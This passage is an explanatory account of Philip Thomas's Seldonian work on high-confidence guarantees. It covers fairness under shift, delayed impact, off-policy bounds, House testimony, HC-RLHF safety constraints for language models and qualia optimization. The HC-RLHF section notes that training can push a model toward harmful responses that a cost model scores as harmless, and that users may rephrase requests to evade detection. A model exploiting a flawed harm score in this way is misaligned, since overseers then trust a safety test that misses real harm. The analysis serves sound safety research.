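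The paper reported that Shifty kept its fairness guarantees without losing accuracy, given enough data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the experiments on the same two datasets, using the original code with small adjustments. Their results supported the fairness guarantees, but they could not confirm that Shifty avoided a loss of accuracy. An error in the reused code could have affected both sets of results.

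### Effects that appear years later

A lending rule can treat two groups equally on the day of the decision and still leave one worse off later, for instance by granting loans that people struggle to repay. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced ELF, an algorithm that lets users constrain such later effects without knowing how decisions cause them. ELF needs records of what happened after an earlier classifier's decisions, such as each applicant's savings rate two years on. It treats a prediction as an action and the later outcome as its reward, and uses importance sampling to estimate how a new classifier would affect people.

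The experiments tested ELF on data about young people in foster care in the United States, using classifiers that predicted who would have a full-time job after leaving care. The constraints required that average later well-being be no worse than under the existing classifier, for Black and for White youth separately, each with δ = 0.1. In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a classifier that violated either constraint. It returned nothing when it had fewer than 1,000 records. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for rival methods, but the difference shrank as the data grew. With 4,096 records it returned a solution 91% of the time.

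The rival methods, including quasi-Seldonian algorithms with ordinary fairness constraints, always violated the constraint for Black youth, but they had not been given that constraint. The well-being scores were artificial. In the main test, each score was 0.9 times the classifier's prediction plus a small random term, so a group's average well-being rose only when the classifier predicted jobs for more of its members. The constraints therefore in effect required at least as many positive predictions for each group as before. The test is a reasonable check of the statistics, but it provides no evidence about real effects on young people's lives.

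Weber and colleagues also point out that data on long-term effects are old by the time anyone can use them. The guarantee holds only if the world hasn't changed since the data were collected, which becomes less plausible the longer the delay.

### Environments that drift

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) relaxed the assumption that the environment does not change, requiring only that it change smoothly. The method uses importance sampling to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed at successive times in the past, fits a trend to these estimates, and forecasts the policy's performance for the period when it will be in use. The safety test applies to this forecast. The guarantee is approximate because the confidence interval comes from a form of bootstrap, and a sudden change that breaks the trend can invalidate the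 guarantee.

### Bounding more than the average

To let users limit rare bad outcomes as well as averages, Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of returns under a new policy. For any value ν, they estimate the probability of a return no higher than ν as

(1/n) · Σ wᵢ · 1[Rᵢ ≤ ν],

where Rᵢ is the return of history i, wᵢ is its importance weight, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They compute confidence intervals for this probability at several values of ν, dividing δ among them. Since the probability can never fall as ν rises, these intervals also limit it at every value in between. The result is a band that contains the whole true curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

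The method bounds any statistic by searching for the least favorable distribution that fits inside the band. A user could limit the variance, the median or the average of the worst 5% of returns, and all of these bounds hold simultaneously. Chandak and colleagues found that these bounds often nearly matched or beat earlier ones designed for the mean or the variance alone. They also extended the method to smoothly changing environments. The method still has the usual weaknesses of importance sampling, especially with long histories.

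### Guarantees from small samples

In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) looked for exact bounds on the mean that are tight enough to use with few observations. Anderson's 1969 bound, which did fairly well in the 2015 mountain car test, requires only that the values lie in a known range. They proved that one of their new bounds, under the same assumption, is at least as tight as Anderson's for every possible sample. In simulations it was substantially tighter for many distributions. A tighter exact bound lets a Seldonian algorithm return a solution with less data and without assuming normality, although heavy-tailed importance weights remain difficult because their range can be enormous.

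### A machine-checked proof and a toolkit

Users also have to trust the mathematics, which can contain errors like the one Thomas corrected in 2017 in the failure probability for repeated policy improvement. In *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yeager, Moss and colleagues (2022) wrote out the argument for off-policy evaluation in HOL4, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. They proved that importance sampling gives correct estimates on average, for both discrete and continuous probabilities, and that a concentration inequality turns these estimates into a valid confidence interval. Writing the proof also forced them to state every assumption.

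The proof doesn't establish that a particular program implements the mathematics correctly, or that a hospital's records satisfy the assumptions. Thomas also warns that accidental or malicious corruption of the data can void the guarantees.

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues (2023) published the *Seldonian Toolkit*, the software used in the tutorial with the deliberately flattened line, for people who want to apply the methods without writing their own safety tests. One of its Python libraries runs Seldonian algorithms with constraints that the user types in. A second library repeats the training on many resampled datasets and plots the same three measures as the *Science* classification experiment: performance, the share of runs that return a solution, and the failure rate. The plots show users before deployment how much data their constraints will probably require.

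The clearest example of outside researchers using the group's software is the reproduction of Shifty, which used the original research code rather than the toolkit. In work closer to practical use, Thomas and Shannon Roberts, also at Amherst, began trials with human participants to study whether Seldonian reinforcement learning can improve automated driving systems' warnings.

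## Language models and Thomas's views on AI safety, 2020 to 2026

In February 2020, three months after the *Science* paper appeared, Thomas testified before a task force of the US House of Representatives on bias in financial software. His public position, which follows from the framework, is that designers carry more of the blame than users when a learning system misbehaves, that an algorithm should follow the user's own definition of harm, and that nobody should demand certainty from it. According to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues did not try to give machines morality or human-like values, and their algorithms do not prevent harms that the user never considered. For example, a lender that limits the gap in loan approvals between men and women gets no protection against a gap between young and old.

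### Advice to Congress

In *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services*, Thomas (2020) used the grade-prediction experiment to argue that lawmakers must first decide what fairness means. Researchers had proposed more than twenty definitions, many of them incompatible. He thought regulators and social scientists should probably choose the definition, with computer scientists advising on which definitions can be satisfied at the same time and how much each would reduce profits. A legal definition could also protect companies, since a firm that meets one reasonable standard can still be accused of bias under another.

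His most specific suggestion was that Congress could "regulate the process rather than the outcome" by requiring algorithms that are fair with high probability, along with ways to find and repair the unfair behavior that will still occur. A law that requires companies to be certain their systems are fair may be impossible to satisfy, because the available records may not represent future applicants.

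If a regulator oversees 1,000 lending models, all trained correctly with δ = 0.05, then on average up to 50 of them could be unfair. A single unfair model is therefore weak evidence that its maker did anything wrong. Thomas left open how regulators should distinguish these correctly trained but unfair models from misuse. He also asked whether rules that look fair in the short term might reinforce inequality, and what should happen when the population changes. His group addressed those two questions in its 2022 papers on ELF and Shifty.

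According to the transcript in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), Bill Foster, the task force's chairman, asked Thomas whether programmers could build the prohibitions of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into an algorithm. Thomas answered that they could for most definitions of fairness, though the algorithm would comply only with high probability. Foster then asked whether regulators would need to see the code. Thomas said this depends on the definition of fairness. A regulator can compare error rates between groups just by observing a system's decisions, but checking compliance with a ban on using race may require inspecting the system itself, because other information about an applicant can stand in for race.

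Two other witnesses pointed to limits that also apply to Seldonian algorithms. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania noted that the usual definitions of fairness protect only groups. A bank can satisfy such a definition while wrongly rejecting a Black applicant, provided it wrongly rejects white applicants at the same rate. Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon argued that a fair algorithm is not enough, because people decide what to do with its output. He wanted agencies to look at outcomes, which they rarely do. Thomas's written proposal puts more weight on process, but it also calls for monitoring, which brings his position closer to Ghani's.

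Neither Thomas's testimony nor his answers dealt with human extinction or with how soon AI might surpass human abilities.

### Training a language model under a limit on harm

Five years later, Thomas and his collaborators applied the framework to language models. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduced a method called HC-RLHF. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main way of adapting a language model to what people want. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

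1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The language model is the policy, with the prompt as its state and the response as its action. Training raises the model's average score but penalizes it for differing too much from the original model, because maximizing the score alone tends to make responses worse.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous, so combining them in a single score means trading one against the other. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, collects separate judgments of the two. It trains a reward model on helpfulness and a cost model on harmfulness, then trains the language model to maximize the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero. It does not limit the probability that the resulting language model breaks this constraint.

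HC-RLHF adds that limit by defining

g(θ) = average cost of the responses of model θ − τ,

where τ is the highest average cost the user will accept. Candidate selection trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint:

estimated average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ.

K is four times the t bound's margin for one batch of training examples plus twice its margin for the held-out data. Chittepu and colleagues chose these multipliers because they worked well in practice. With batches of 128 responses, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, K would be about 0.5. The final test would require the average cost to be only about 0.02 standard deviations below τ, so a model that satisfies the training constraint should usually pass easily.

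During training, the algorithm enforces the constraint with a penalty. It raises the penalty's weight, λ, while the estimated cost is too high and lowers it when the estimate is below the limit. The user therefore sets τ and does not have to guess λ.

For the safety test, the trained model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm applies the t bound to those scores. Using the t bound makes HC-RLHF quasi-Seldonian, but Hoeffding's inequality can replace it if the costs have known limits. If the model fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), and the user may go back to the base model.

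### How it compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues used HC-RLHF to train three small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and compared the results with those of Safe RLHF. Both methods used the same reward and cost models. On prompts where both methods' responses counted as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's response higher 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, the two larger models. But the HC-RLHF models had been trained to score well on this same reward model.

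OpenAI's GPT-4 provided a more independent judgment, comparing the responses of the two LLaMA3.2-3B versions. The last column below ignores ties and gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good:

| Comparison | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | HC-RLHF losses | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% | about 1% |
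| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% | about 6% |
| Overall, 83 safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% | about 19% |

The evidence is fairly strong for greater helpfulness but weaker for greater harmlessness. These comparisons also involve only one trained model per method, so they can't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

A separate experiment measured the failure rate with the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. In 30 trials, each with 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the constraint. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. All 30 candidates were safe and passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked but does not show whether the test would have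 caught an unsafe model.

Chittepu and colleagues also tried five values of the limit τ on LLaMA3.2-3B, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held-out ones. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. They ran this comparison once and acknowledge that a single trial cannot establish a failure rate.

### What the cost score measures

The guarantee limits the average cost, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 99 responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +20, the average is −1.78 and the model satisfies a limit of zero.

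It also limits the cost model's score, which may not match the harm people would see. Training pushes the language model toward responses with low scores, including any harmful ones that the cost model mistakes for harmless. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't solve this, because the same cost model scores those responses.

Even the zero point of the score is uncertain. Safe RLHF originally trained its cost model with extra terms that pushed the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues dropped these terms and trained only on comparisons. The preference formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every cost would leave every prediction unchanged. But it would raise an average cost of −3 to +2, and a language model that had met the limit of zero would now violate it. So neither a limit of 0 nor a lower limit of −9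 corresponds to a known amount of harm.

The framework allows a more meaningful constraint, such as requiring that at most 0.1% of responses be harmful. People could label each held-out response as harmful or not. With δ = 0.1, an exact test would need about 2,300 labeled responses, none of them harmful. Human labeling would cost more than automatic scoring, but a user unfamiliar with the cost model could understand the result.

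Any such test also depends on the prompts used. Chittepu and colleagues caution that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use. Harmful requests may become more common, and users may rephrase them to evade detection. The Shifty algorithms can account for changes in the proportions of known groups within known ranges, but a new way of asking for something dangerous doesn't belong to any group in the old data.

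### Keeping an existing policy within limits

HC-RLHF trains a model and then accepts or rejects it as a whole. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a less drastic option when the user already has one policy known to be safe and another that performs better but is untested. The method limits how much more likely any action can be than under the safe policy. With a very low limit, the system behaves almost exactly like the safe policy, and as the limit rises, it behaves more like the untested one.

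The method chooses the limit with data from the safe policy. It uses importance sampling to estimate the risk at each setting, starting with the most cautious and moving to less cautious ones only while the estimated risk plus a margin for error stays within the user's tolerance α. To choose an action, the system draws from one of the policies and randomly rejects some draws so that the rest follow the chosen mixture. This requires extra computation but no retraining. The limit also keeps down the importance weights, which had grown to over a million in the ten-page advertising example.

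A Seldonian algorithm limits how often training produces a solution whose average harm is too high, whereas conformal policy control keeps the expected loss at or below α, averaged over both the data used to choose the limit and future actions. Some datasets could therefore lead to a policy whose risk is above α, as long as lower risk from other datasets keeps the average at or below α. A user who needs to limit how often that happens would still want a bound on its probability, like the Seldonian δ. However, the conformal method can fall back on behavior close to the safe policy when a Seldonian algorithm would return NSF.

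Prinster and colleagues tested their method on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule design task, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that could not be made. Like most Seldonian algorithms, the method assumes that the environment itself does not change.

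### If AI systems had experiences

Thomas now studies whether an AI system's own experiences could matter. According to UMass Amherst's *Philip Thomas*, he directs the Computational Minds and Agent Well-Being (CMAW) Laboratory. He led the Autonomous Learning Laboratory from 2017 to 2026 and is now a faculty affiliate there. The new CMAW Lab says its two questions are how computation relates to experience and how to design AI systems that achieve their goals while optimizing for their own well-being.

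In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) explores what would follow if AI systems had qualia, which are subjective experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red. He does not claim that they do. He also assumes that if a process in a machine plays the same role as one behind a human experience, it produces a similar experience. Thomas traces his study of the philosophy behind these questions to a 2018 conversation with Will Dabney.

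Thomas's motivating example is a rat that learns to change compartments when a light comes on. A trainer can shock the rat when it stays or feed it when it moves. Both methods can teach the same behavior, but presumably they feel very different to the rat. Thomas asks whether designers could make a similar choice for AI systems. In his formulation, designers try to increase both the system's performance, p, and the quality of its experience, q. One version maximizes p while requiring q to stay above a chosen level. This requirement resembles a behavioral constraint, but it doesn't include a probability. The main difficulty is deciding how to compute q.

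Total reward seems a natural measure, and adding a constant c to every reward would raise it. This can change what the system learns. If it loses 1 point for each step until it finishes a task, it should finish quickly, but with a bonus of 2 points per step it gains by delaying. The designer can prevent this by having the algorithm subtract c before using the reward. Many learning algorithms rely on the prediction error

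reward + γ · v(next state) − v(current state),

where v is the predicted future reward and γ discounts later rewards. With the change, the error becomes

(reward + c) − c + γ · v(next state) − v(current state),

which is the same number. The system learns and acts exactly as before, yet its total reward can be as high as the designer likes.

A programmer can "add" c without changing anything inside the machine, by deciding that the same bits stand for a larger number. The eight bits 10100100, for example, can stand for 164, for −36 if the first bit is a minus sign, or for 37 if the computer reads them from right to left. If total reward measured experience, reinterpreting the bits would make the system happier, which Thomas considers unreasonable if experience depends on what a system computes. The cost model's zero point is also arbitrary, but it determines whether a model passes a safety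 test.

Measuring experience by the prediction error has a similar problem, because a designer can add and subtract a constant here too. The idea came from evidence that dopamine signals such errors in the brain, but more recent neuroscience links dopamine more to wanting things than to enjoying them.

Some statistics don't depend on how a machine represents its numbers. One is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. This independence makes it mathematically suitable, but is no reason to think that a system with more mutual information feels better. Thomas's preferred candidate is reinforcement, the degree to which learning makes a recent action more likely. If an update raises the action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.5, whatever numbers the machine uses for rewards. But this measure would give a system that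 had stopped learning a constant score of 1 per step, however good or bad its situation. The measure is also hard to define for systems whose memory mixes beliefs about the current situation with what they have learned about how to act.

Another difficulty is deciding whose experience counts. Thomas's first formulation placed an adjustable interface between the agent and its environment. A designer could put the system that does the work inside this interface and build a second agent in a pleasant artificial world. Performance and measured experience would both be excellent, but the calculation would ignore the working system's experience. Thomas removed the interface from his later formulations to rule this out.

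Derek Lacy, an undergraduate working with Thomas, modified two standard learning algorithms to favor reinforcement and tested them on simulated robots and Atari games. Thomas reported in a later talk, also titled *Qualia Optimization*, that the change sometimes caused little loss of performance. He told the audience that the talk would end "without a satisfying formalization or guess" about what might feel good or bad to an agent. He is still looking for a measure that agrees with human experience and does not depend on how a machine represents its numbers.
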